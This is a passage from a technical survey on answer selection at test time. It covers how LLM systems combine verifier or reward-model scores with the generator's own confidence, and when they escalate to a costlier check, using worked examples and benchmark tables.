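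The same limit applies to CoRefine's tests. On the two AIME papers and BRUMO, a majority vote of 20 left only about three to five of the 30 problems unsolved, so no method could have shown a significant improvement over it in a single run. HMMT left more room for improvement, with 8 unsolved problems for DeepSeek-8B and 12 for Qwen3-32B. Repeating the runs, as Jin and colleagues did, reduces noise from random sampling but does not add problems.

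## Combining a verifier's score with the model's own signals

The last two sections mostly described using confidence in place of a verifier. A system that has both can use each to catch some of the other's mistakes, provided they don't make the same ones.

### When a second signal helps

In the first section's example, the generator is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Acceptance multiplies an answer's odds of being right by nine, which raises the probability from 30% to 79%.

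Suppose also, as before, that the generator is highly confident in 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. High confidence multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 7/3, which raises the probability to 0.90. Low confidence multiplies the odds by 3/7, which lowers the probability to 0.62.

These multipliers are likelihood ratios, and multiplying them is valid only if the two signals are conditionally independent. This means the verifier's verdict must be unrelated to the generator's confidence among right answers and, separately, among wrong answers. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers when this condition holds and when it fails.

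| Verdict | Confidence | Right answers | Wrong, independent errors | Share right | Wrong, shared errors | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | High | 189 | 21 | 90% | 49 | 79% |
| Accepted | Low | 81 | 49 | 62% | 21 | 79% |
| Rejected | High | 21 | 189 | 10% | 161 | 12% |
| Rejected | Low | 9 | 441 | 2% | 469 | 2% |

With shared errors, the generator is highly confident in 70% of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the same percentage as for right answers. An accepted answer then has a 79% chance of being right whether the generator's confidence is high or low. If the generator were highly confident in all 70 of the accepted wrong answers, requiring high confidence would lower precision to 73%.

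Testing each signal separately would not reveal the problem, because in both versions of the example the generator is highly confident in 30% of all wrong answers and the verifier accepts 10% of all wrong answers. A designer needs to know how well confidence separates right from wrong among the answers the verifier accepts.

### Votes weighted by a verifier

When a system has several traces, it can add up the evidence for each answer. The simplest version of verifier-weighted voting gives each trace a vote equal to its verifier score. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weight from likelihood ratios. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each trace contributes

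w = log[P(score | right) / P(score | wrong)] + log[q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

to the total for its answer. Here q is the generator's chance of being right on this question, and m is the number of different candidate answers. The first term measures the verifier's evidence. The second measures how much a vote from this generator is worth before anyone checks it. The formula assumes that traces are independent given the right answer, that each score depends only on its own trace, and that all wrong answers are equally likely.

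Suppose five traces for √(y − 1) = 4 end in 15, 15, 15, 17 and 9, and that q is 0.5. With the verifier above, an accepted trace has a weight of 2.89 and a rejected one −1.50. If the verifier accepts the 17 and only one of the three 15s, the total for 15 is −0.12, and 17 wins with 2.89. Majority voting would return 15, and so would adding raw scores of 0.9 for accepted traces and 0.1 for rejected ones, which gives 15 a total of 1.1 against 0.9 for 17. Adding raw scores counts a rejected trace as weak support for its answer, although the rejection is evidence against that answer.

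Kuang and colleagues found that low PRM scores deserved negative weights across the model pairs they examined, but that the best weights varied greatly from pair to pair. They therefore fit the weights to each pair using problems with known answers. One of their methods uses

w = logit(s) − logit(b)

where s is the PRM's score, logit(s) is log[s / (1 − s)], and b is the score at which a vote counts for nothing. The system chooses the b that gives the best accuracy on the known problems.

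The tests covered 35 combinations of five generators, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and seven PRMs. The method beat voting with raw scores while using about 37% as much computation on MATH and 21% as much on MATH-500. As with CISC, a large reduction in samples can come with a small gain in accuracy.

The method uses less information from the generator than the formula suggests. The fitted b is the same for every question, so it cannot reflect how hard each question is for the generator. Another version estimates q for each question, but by averaging calibrated PRM scores, so if the PRM overrates the traces for a question, the estimate of q will also be too high.

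### Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency

Weighted voting cannot recover a right answer that no trace reached. Beam search can steer the generator towards one, but it tends to select steps that the verifier overrates. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, propose a method, VGSC, that steers each trace separately and leaves more to chance. It aims to choose each step with probability proportional to

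P × V^α × Q^α

P is the probability that the generator writes the step. V is a PRM's estimate that the step is correct, and Q is a second model's estimate that the trace will eventually reach the right answer. The exponent α controls how strongly the two verifiers influence the choice.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The generator proposes a next step by ordinary sampling.
2. The system accepts the step with probability w = V^α × Q^α. If it rejects the step, the generator proposes another.
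3. After five rejections, the system picks one of the five proposals at random, with chances proportional to w / (1 − w).
4. The system builds five traces independently in this way and takes an unweighted majority vote.

In VGSC, the generator's probability matters only through sampling, where likely steps are proposed more often. VGSC never calculates token confidence as a separate score, so its results do not show whether confidence adds anything to a verifier. When α is zero, VGSC accepts every proposal and becomes ordinary majority voting.

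Suppose the generator proposes the right step, y − 1 = 16, with probability 60% and the wrong step, y − 1 = 8, with probability 40%. Suppose also that V × Q is 0.72 for the right step and 0.03 for the wrong one. With α = 1, the trace continues with the right step about 97% of the time. With α = 10, the system would accept the right step less than 4% of the time when it is proposed, and would reject all five proposals 89% of the time. The fallback would then almost certainly choose the right step if it was among the five.

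At high values of α, VGSC therefore often comes close to picking the best of five proposals. In the main experiments, 46% of steps reached the fallback with α = 1, and 67% did with α = 10. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that if the estimates are exact, steps accepted before the fallback follow the intended distribution exactly, but the fallback only approximates it. VGSC still differs from beam search in that its traces never compete with one another, so one overrated trace cannot crowd out the rest.

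#### Results and cost

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the generator and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to supply V. Fadeeva and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of that PRM to supply Q. They sampled ten continuations from each partial trace in the training data and trained the copy to predict the share that reached the right answer. Both voting methods in the table use 25 traces. The beam searches and VGSC keep five traces with five proposals for each. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over five runs.

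| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights and Knaves | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 14,778 |
| Verifier-weighted vote | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 14,791 |
| Beam search with V | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 19,837 |
| Beam search with Q, then majority vote | 79.0 | 43.8 | 66.6 | 49.5 | 64.5 | 60.7 | 12,639 |
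| VGSC, α = 5 | 81.2 | 44.4 | 70.1 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 61.9 | 13,839 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 15,179 |

VGSC had the best average, but its lead over weighted voting depends partly on how the vote combines the step scores. Weighting each trace by its lowest step score, instead of the product of its step scores, raised the weighted vote's average to 61.1%. Nearly all of that gain came from Knights and Knaves, a set of only 100 logic puzzles.

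Token counts also don't reflect most of the computation, because the verifier is much larger than the generator. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that VGSC with α = 10 needs 6.5 times as much computation as the majority vote, and the weighted vote 5.7 times as much. With the computation VGSC uses, a system could take a majority vote over about 160 traces instead of 25.

The next table shows average accuracy on the same benchmarks with other generators and with ReProbe, the small probes from Ni and colleagues, in place of the PRMs.

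| Generator and verifier | Majority vote of 25 | Weighted vote of 25 | VGSC, α = 10 | VGSC, best α of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PRM | 56.2 | 59.4 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PRM | 54.2 | 55.3 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, PRM | 67.0 | 70.2 | 69.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ReProbe | 55.5 | 55.0 | 54.9 | 56.2 |

The gain nearly disappears in the last two rows, even when α is chosen using the test results. With Llama, VGSC greatly improved accuracy but used more than twice as many tokens as either vote. With ReProbe, it was about as accurate as majority voting and used 30% fewer tokens.

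ReProbe reads the generator's internal states, so the last row also tests steering by the generator's own signals. The result was worst on CommonsenseQA, where VGSC with α = 10 scored 41.7%, compared with 47.8% for majority voting. Fadeeva and colleagues trained the probes on mathematics, which may explain why they gave poor guidance on everyday questions.

#### Which parts matter

In VGSC, using V and Q together worked better than using either alone, but the differences were small at α = 10, where average accuracy was 61.8% with V, 62.4% with Q and 63.1% with both. At α = 5, accuracy with Q alone was much lower, at 57.5%.

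Combining the two signals could make beam search worse. When the search returned its top trace, it scored 58.7% with Q alone and 53.6% with V × Q. When it took a majority vote of its five traces, the scores were almost equal, at 60.7% with Q alone and 60.8% with V × Q.

An OlympiadBench problem about a sequence of integers shows how V can mislead a search. Each term is twice the previous one plus one, and beam search guided by V kept writing out terms, up to the 21st. The PRM scored step after step at 1.000 because each was correct, but the trace got no closer to a proof. Q is meant to penalise such correct but useless steps.

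Steering also helped the generator find more right answers. On a sample of 100 OlympiadBench problems, VGSC with α = 5 reached the right answer in at least one trace on 52 problems, compared with 46 for ordinary sampling. But steering can also pass on the verifier's mistakes. One ScienceQA question asks whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The PRM gave higher scores to traces that compared the words' meanings instead of their alphabetical order. Majority voting gave the right answer, but weighted voting and VGSC gave the wrong one.

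### Verifiers that report their own uncertainty

VGSC treats V and Q as probabilities, but PRM scores are often too high. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared PRM scores with how often a generator reached the right answer when it continued from the same partial trace. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the generator, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had a calibration error of 0.11 on MATH-500 and 0.51 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams.

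An ordinary PRM's score also takes no account of which generator will continue the trace, although a strong generator may finish a solution that a weak one cannot. Park and colleagues therefore recalibrate the PRM for each generator, using continuations that the generator wrote for 500 training problems. They also have the PRM predict several quantiles of the success probability instead of one value. For a prediction r of quantile β, when the measured success rate is p, the training loss is

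β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

For the 10% quantile, the loss penalizes predicting too high nine times as heavily as predicting too low by the same amount. This produces a cautious estimate that the true success probability should exceed about 90% of the time. Recalibration reduced the two errors above to 0.09 and 0.07.

The system uses this estimate to decide how many traces to sample. If each trace has probability p of being right, the number needed for a probability C of getting at least one right answer is

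N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For C = 0.99, this gives 13 traces when p is 0.3 and 90 when p is 0.05. If an overconfident PRM estimates p at 0.99, one trace seems to be enough. The formula guarantees only that a right answer is likely to be among the traces. The system still needs a verifier to find it, so false positives can push accuracy well below C.

Park and colleagues tested this on best-of-N with at most 64 traces. The PRM estimated p from the question before the generator produced any text. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent.

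| Generator | Single trace | Best of 64 | Adaptive, original PRM | Adaptive, calibrated PRM | Share of 64 traces used, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7 | 76.6 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 82.4 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 34% |
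| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 31% |

With the original PRM, the system sampled just over one trace per problem and gained almost nothing. With the calibrated PRM, it kept most of the benefit of 64 traces with much less compute, losing 0.7 to 2.2 points. On the AIME problems, it used 91% to 100% of the maximum, so it saved little compute where success was unlikely.

#### BetaPRM

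A low estimate of success and an unreliable estimate are different things. A PRM may be sure that a trace has a 50% chance of success, or may give 50% because it cannot tell. BetaPRM, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, outputs two numbers for each step. One is the expected success probability, μ, and the other is a concentration, κ, which is high when the model considers that estimate reliable. Together they define a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its standard deviation is

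σ = √[μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)]

If μ is 0.8, σ is 0.18 when κ is 4 and 0.04 when κ is 99.

For each partial trace, the training data record K, the number of 16 sampled continuations that reached the right answer. An ordinary PRM learns to predict K/16 as if it were the exact probability of success. But if the true probability is 0.5, K/16 has a standard deviation of 0.125 from chance alone. BetaPRM is instead trained to predict a distribution under which the observed K is likely. A penalty proportional to |μ − K/16| × κ discourages high concentration (κ) when the estimate (μ) is far from K/16.

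The experiments used vision-language models on mathematics problems, many with images. InternVL2.5-8B wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the system chose the one with the highest average μ after subtracting a penalty for steps with a large σ. Across four benchmarks, this method was on average 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate than selection with an ordinary PRM trained on the same data, depending on the model used to build the PRM. The two methods differed in both training and selection rule, so the gain does not come from the uncertainty estimate alone.

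BetaPRM can also be used to decide when to stop sampling. For each solution, the system calculates an average score S, which is μ minus a multiple of σ, and an average uncertainty U. It stops when the best solution's S − cU is higher than every other solution's S + cU, where c sets how cautious the rule is. Otherwise, it cuts off a strong competitor at a low-scoring or uncertain step and has the generator continue from there.

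Compared with always writing 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points in eight tests. Some of these gains amount to very few problems. The OlympiadBench scores imply a test of 150 problems, so each 1.3-point gain there is two more problems solved.

An ordinary PRM can supply a cruder uncertainty estimate, √[μ(1 − μ)], which is largest when the score μ is near 0.5. With this estimate, accuracy was 0.7 to 3.6 points lower than with BetaPRM, and the system usually used more tokens. A learned reliability score may still miss errors that the PRM makes consistently, because it comes from the same model and training data.

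### Majority of the Bests

*Majority of the Bests* (MoB), by Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), makes best-of-N less dependent on one overrated trace by running it many times on random samples of the traces. Each time, MoB draws m of the N traces with replacement and records the answer from the highest-scoring one. After thousands of repetitions, it returns the answer recorded most often. The method requires no extra generated text, and the repeated draws take very little computation.

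Suppose there are ten traces and m is 3. The top-scoring trace is wrong, the next three are right, and the remaining six share the top trace's wrong answer. Best-of-N returns the wrong answer, and so does majority voting, by seven to three. In MoB, the top trace wins whenever it is drawn, which happens 27.1% of the time, and one of the other six wrong traces wins 21.6% of the time. One of the three right traces wins the remaining 51.3% of the time, so MoB returns the right answer.

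The size of m determines how much the scores matter. With m = 1, MoB is the same as majority voting. With m = N, the top-scoring trace wins at least 63% of the draws, so MoB always agrees with best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues recommend setting m to √N or using an automatic rule to find a value at which the distribution of winners is stable.

With 128 traces per problem, MoB beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations of three generators, two reward models and five benchmarks. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500, using the automatic rule for m.

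| Generator and reward model | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Reward-weighted vote | MoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ArmoRM | 60.6 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRM | 56.7 | 60.7 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 55.0 | 52.9 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |

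MoB beat best-of-N by 2.5 to 11.4 points, but it beat reward-weighted voting by 0 to 2.5 points. MoB has the advantage of using only the order of the scores, whereas a weighted vote also depends on their scale. With Qwen2.5-3B and GRM on CommonsenseQA, the weighted vote scored 54.9%, compared with 77.4% for MoB and 76.2% for majority voting.

MoB helps when best-of-N is more likely to pick the right answer than any other answer, but is far from certain to pick it. If best-of-N is most likely to pick a wrong answer, MoB will pick that answer more consistently than best-of-N does. MoB can also do worse than best-of-N when the reward model is accurate but the generator rarely produces the right answer, because many of the smaller draws will contain no correct trace.

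### Hard filters and soft weights

Best-of-N is an extreme form of hard filtering, since it discards every trace but one. Soft weighting keeps all the traces and gives more weight to those with higher scores. On MATH-500, reward-weighted voting beat best-of-N in all six combinations above. But with Qwen2.5-3B and GRM, it did worse than best-of-N on two of the other four benchmarks. With token confidence, Fu and colleagues gained more on average from a strict filter than from weighting the votes, though the filter sometimes made results worse.

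The likelihood-ratio formula helps explain these mixed results. A soft weight is useful if it reflects how much evidence the score provides, which a raw score may not do. A filter avoids this problem, but it keeps a trace just above the cutoff and discards one just below it, even though their scores are nearly the same.

If problems with known answers are available, soft weights fitted to them should usually work better than raw weights or a strict filter. Kuang and colleagues fit such weights for PRM scores, and CISC's temperature does something similar for confidence. Without such problems, MoB is a reasonable compromise for verifier scores because it needs no fitted weights and still uses every trace. The same choice arises when training rewards come from votes, which a later section covers.

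### Direct tests of using both

The closest test of a verifier together with the generator's own signals comes from Liang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*. Their system starts with four traces and has three options. It can return the answer the verifier prefers, return the majority answer, or sample more traces, up to 48. A small controller reads features that include the verifier's score, its margin over the alternatives and the agreement between traces. It then estimates the chance of success for each option and chooses the one with the highest value of

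chance of success − λ × computation − β × uncertainty

where λ sets the price of computation and β sets the penalty for an unreliable estimate. The table averages results over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Computation is relative to the verifier's choice from 48 traces.

| Method | MATH | AIME 2025 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's choice from 48 | 81.0% | 64.2% | 1.00 |
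| Majority vote of 48 | 82.4% | 64.6% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote of 32 | 82.1% | 62.5% | 0.78 |
| Rule based on the verifier's margin | 80.7% | 59.4% | 0.63 |
| Controller, uncalibrated | 81.9% | 60.8% | 0.61 |
| Controller, calibrated | 82.6% | 62.5% | 0.59 |
| Controller, calibrated, with uncertainty penalty | 82.4% | 62.8% | 0.55 |

The full controller was about as accurate as a majority vote of 32 traces and used 30% less computation. It was also more accurate than the rule based on the verifier's margin alone, and used less computation, which is some evidence that the extra signals help. But the controller also learned from labelled examples, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the added signals. Liang and Kawaguchi present the method as a way to allocate computation, and do not claim that it makes the model a better reasoner in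 general.

Another approach builds the generator's internal signals into the verifier. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that inserts a special token at any point in a trace. The token activates a small set of extra weights that use the results the generator has already stored for the earlier text, and the model outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training requires only knowing whether each trace ends correctly. The target score starts at 0.5 and moves linearly to 1 if the trace ends correctly or 0 if it doesn't, so in a trace that ends incorrectly, even the correct steps before the mistake get falling targets.

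Zhuang and colleagues trained a verifier on the generator's internal states and tested it on mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. It outperformed earlier internal and external verifiers, and stopping weak traces early cut token use by up to 90%. However, it was used in place of an external verifier, so the results don't show how well the two would work together.

A more direct test would compare four ways of choosing among the same traces with the same total computation: using neither signal, the verifier alone, token confidence alone, and both. It would also report how well confidence ranks the verifier's accepted answers within each problem, to show whether the two signals' errors overlap. None of the main comparisons above does this. Their generator signals are sampling frequency, agreement or trained probes, so the rise from 0.79 to 0.90 in the opening example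 is still a calculation that assumes independence.

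## Deciding when a cheap check is enough and when to pay for a better one

A verifier's score and the model's own confidence usually take little enough compute to calculate for every answer. Some systems can also use a far more reliable check, such as an expert's review, but it costs too much to use every time. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study when a system should use the more expensive check in their ICML paper, *When to Trust the Cheap Check*.

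They call the cheap score weak verification and the reliable check strong verification. The weak score can come from an LLM judge, a reward model or the generator's own confidence, as long as it is a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for right answers. For each answer, the system can accept it, reject it, or pay for the strong check and follow its verdict. Three measures describe how well this works:

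- The wrong acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without a strong check.
- The wrong rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects without one.
- The strong check rate is the share of all answers that it sends to the strong check.

Kiyani and colleagues assume the strong check is always right, so the first two measures are ρ+ and ρ− for the whole system.

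### The two-threshold rule

Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs 10, rejecting a right one costs 2, and a strong check costs 1. A calibrated score s is the answer's chance of being right, so the expected costs are

- accept: 10(1 − s)
- reject: 2s
- strong check: 1

Accepting costs less than checking when s is above 0.9, and rejecting costs less than checking when s is below 0.5. Between these thresholds, the system should run the check. At a score of 0.7, for example, accepting would cost 3 on average and rejecting 1.4, both more than the check. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a rule of this form is optimal for any costs when the score is calibrated.

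The middle band narrows as the cost c of a check rises. Its thresholds are c/2 and 1 − c/10, which meet at 0.83 when c is 1.67. If c is any higher, the system should never check. It should accept answers above 0.83 and reject the rest.

Calibration alone does not reduce the number of strong checks. If the generator is right 70% of the time and the score is always 0.7, every answer falls in the middle band and gets a strong check, at a cost of 1. Suppose instead that half the answers score 0.98 and half score 0.42, still with perfect calibration. The system then accepts the first half and rejects the second, with no strong checks and an average cost of 0.52. The difference comes from what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, meaning that scores are often close to 0 or 1.

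### What overconfidence does

An overconfident score moves answers from the middle band into the accepted group. The table shows 1,000 answers under the same costs, with a score that is too high for one group.

| Answers | Share right | Calibrated score | Action | Overconfident score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 96% | 0.96 | Accept | 0.96 | Accept |
| 400 | 80% | 0.80 | Check | 0.92 | Accept |
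| 200 | 30% | 0.30 | Reject | 0.30 | Reject |

With the calibrated score, the system accepts 400 answers unchecked, of which 16 (4%) are wrong, and the strong check catches another 80 wrong answers in the middle group. With the overconfident score, the system accepts 800 answers unchecked, of which 96 (12%) are wrong. Checking costs fall by 400, but the cost of wrong acceptances rises by 800, so the total cost rises from 680 to 1,080.

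The overconfident score still ranks the three groups correctly, so raising the accept threshold above 0.92 would correct for the overconfidence. But the system first has to detect that it is accepting too many wrong answers.

### Learning the thresholds as answers arrive

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, selective strong verification (SSV), adjusts both thresholds during use. The operator sets a target α for the wrong acceptance rate and β for the wrong rejection rate, instead of putting a cost on each mistake. For each new answer:

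1. The system computes the weak score.
2. If the score is between the thresholds, the system runs the strong check.
3. If the score is above the accept threshold or below the reject threshold, the system usually acts without a strong check. With a small probability q, it runs one anyway and follows the verdict.
4. After any strong check, the system updates the thresholds. Without one, it learns nothing about whether the answer was right and leaves them alone.

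The accept threshold moves only when the strong check finds that an answer is wrong. If the answer's score was above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − α)/q, where η is a step size. If the score was in the middle band, the threshold falls by ηα. The reject threshold moves only when the strong check finds that an answer is right, with the directions reversed and β in place of α. The algorithm also prevents the two thresholds from crossing.

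Suppose α and q are both 0.1 and η is 0.01. Each wrong answer found above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.09, and each one in the middle band lowers it by 0.001. If 10 out of every 100 wrong answers score above the threshold, the random checks find one of them on average, which raises the threshold by 0.09. If the other 90 are all in the middle band, together they lower it by 0.09. The threshold therefore settles where 10% of wrong answers score above it, which is the target. Dividing by q makes the one wrong answer the system finds count as ten, which accounts for the nine it misses.

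The random checks are essential. Without them, the system would never detect a wrong answer above the accept threshold, so nothing could raise the threshold. Every wrong answer in the middle band would lower it a little, and the system would accept more and more answers.

### What the guarantee covers

For any number of answers fixed in advance, Kiyani and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the wrong acceptance rate is at most α plus

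(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √[2 log(4/δ)/(Nq)] + log(4/δ)/(3Nq)

where N is the number of wrong answers so far and q is the lowest probability of a random check. The same bound holds for wrong rejections, with β in place of α and N counting right answers. The proof assumes nothing about the questions, the generator or the quality of the weak score, so it still holds if the questions become harder over time.

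However, the extra terms shrink slowly. With q at 0.1, η at 0.05 and 95% confidence, they add 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000, so a small deployment could far exceed its target without violating the guarantee.

The guarantee also does not set a minimum precision for accepted answers. The verifier in the first section's example would meet a 10% target, but about two thirds of the answers it accepted on the harder problems were wrong.

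The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of question separately. A system could accept very few wrong answers in algebra and many in geometry, as long as the average was low enough. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because SSV uses only the score, not the question.

SSV also doesn't guarantee savings. If the weak scores were random numbers, SSV with both targets at 10% would accept a random tenth of answers, reject another tenth and run the stronger check on the remaining 80%.

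### Results on mathematics and Sudoku

Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on MATH problems at difficulty levels 2, 3 and 5. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, DeepSeek-Chat supplied the weak score, and GPT-4o acted as the strong check by comparing each answer with the reference. The system examined one solution at a time until it accepted one or ran out of attempts.

Both error rates ended close to their targets, at 4.3% to 5.3% for targets of 5% and 19.2% to 20.4% for targets of 20%. These runs used different step sizes and starting thresholds for different targets and difficulty levels. An operator has to choose these settings before seeing the answers, so error rates may end further from their targets in real use.

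On Level 5, SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking every solution reached 63.5% with 2.8 checks. SSV saved fewer strong checks here than on the easier levels because the weak score was less informative, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.88 on Level 2.

Even on Level 2, the score was a poor estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. Its mean squared error was 0.089, whereas always predicting the generator's accuracy of 92.2% would have given an error of 0.072. Fixed thresholds like 0.5 and 0.9 would have been unreliable with this score, but SSV could still use its ranking.

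In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in 4×4 Sudoku grids one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and a program with access to the solution served as the strong check. In the table, both error targets are equal, and the weak-only system chose the highest-scoring of several moves.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
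| SSV, 1% targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| SSV, 5% targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, 10% targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, 30% targets | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Weak score only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 5% targets, SSV used 61% fewer strong checks, and the share of puzzles it solved fell by 2.1 percentage points. Looser targets lowered that share further, because one wrong digit can make the rest of a puzzle unsolvable.

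#### Weaker verifiers

SSV did much worse with smaller verifiers. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, ran it with Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B as the weak verifiers and GPT-4o-mini as the generator. They set both targets to 20% on four datasets of mathematics, logic puzzles and trivia. The wrong acceptance rate exceeded the target for both verifiers on every dataset, ranging from 26% to 84%. This does not contradict the guarantee, because the bound is loose for datasets of this size (at most 3,000 answers each). On MATH, both verifiers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83 to 0.84.

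Hajihashemi and Shen's own method, OMVV, chooses one of the two verifiers for each answer and learns from the strong checks which is more useful for the resources it takes. It also combines the verifier's score with agreement between the generator's samples. Both error rates stayed below 20% on all four datasets. On MATH, OMVV accepted 16.5% of wrong answers, while SSV accepted 76.6% with one verifier and 58.5% with the other. However, OMVV rejected 19.2% of right answers, compared with about 8% for SSV. Per answer, OMVV used 0.31 times the resources of a strong check, compared with 0.37 and 0.34 for SSV with the two verifiers.

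SSV did not have the agreement signal in this comparison, so the results do not show how much the choice of verifier contributed. The cost figures also imply that OMVV sent about 87% of the MATH answers to the cheaper verifier, which is inconsistent with its reported chance of choosing that verifier (55% on easy problems and 19% on hard ones).

### When the better check is another model

The better check is often a stronger model, which also makes mistakes. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes an early system in which LLM judges pass uncertain cases to stronger judges, with a guarantee on how often the verdicts agree with people's.

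*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with current models. JEV is a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6. The paper's system accepts JEV's verdict if JEV's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses GPT-6. One threshold is enough because every verdict is a choice between labels and there is nothing to reject.

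On 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the other 1,106, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. Li and colleagues then fixed a threshold in advance and applied it to 1,610 new pairs of responses, where the task was to pick the better response. The system sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

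The savings depend on how well the cheap judge does the task. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee.

Setting the threshold requires labelled examples from the task itself, and a small sample can mislead. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold by its measured accuracy carried about a 45% risk of losing more than two points. Choosing it by a cautious lower estimate of that accuracy reduced the risk to about 5%.

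No confidence threshold helps much when the cheap judge is wrong with high confidence. When the worse response was more elaborately written, 7.9% of JEV's verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better response was more elaborate. On general responses with no reference text, JEV's average confidence was 0.91, but it agreed with only 53.5% of human labels. GPT-5.4 agreed with only 56.0%, so passing these cases to it would have helped little.

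### Automating cases at a fixed accuracy

Many organisations would rather set a minimum accuracy for the answers they release and send the rest to a person. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured how many answers an organisation could automate under this rule using different confidence scores. Gemma-2-2b-it, a model with 2 billion parameters, answered 81% of 10,705 questions correctly. Almost all the questions (98.5%) came from SQuAD, a reading test whose answers appear in a given passage.

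They compared eight scores. The probe is a linear model applied to the generator's last internal state. The three text classifiers take only the passage, question and answer as input. Laya is an open model built to return probabilities for decisions. The LLM judge is Gemma itself, called separately. The last three columns give the share of answers that could be automated using each score at the required accuracy.

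| Score | AUROC | Calibration error | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text classifier, XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.27 | 75.2% | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| Text classifier, random forest | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Text classifier, linear | 0.80 | 0.23 | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Probability of answer tokens | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
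| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| LLM judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

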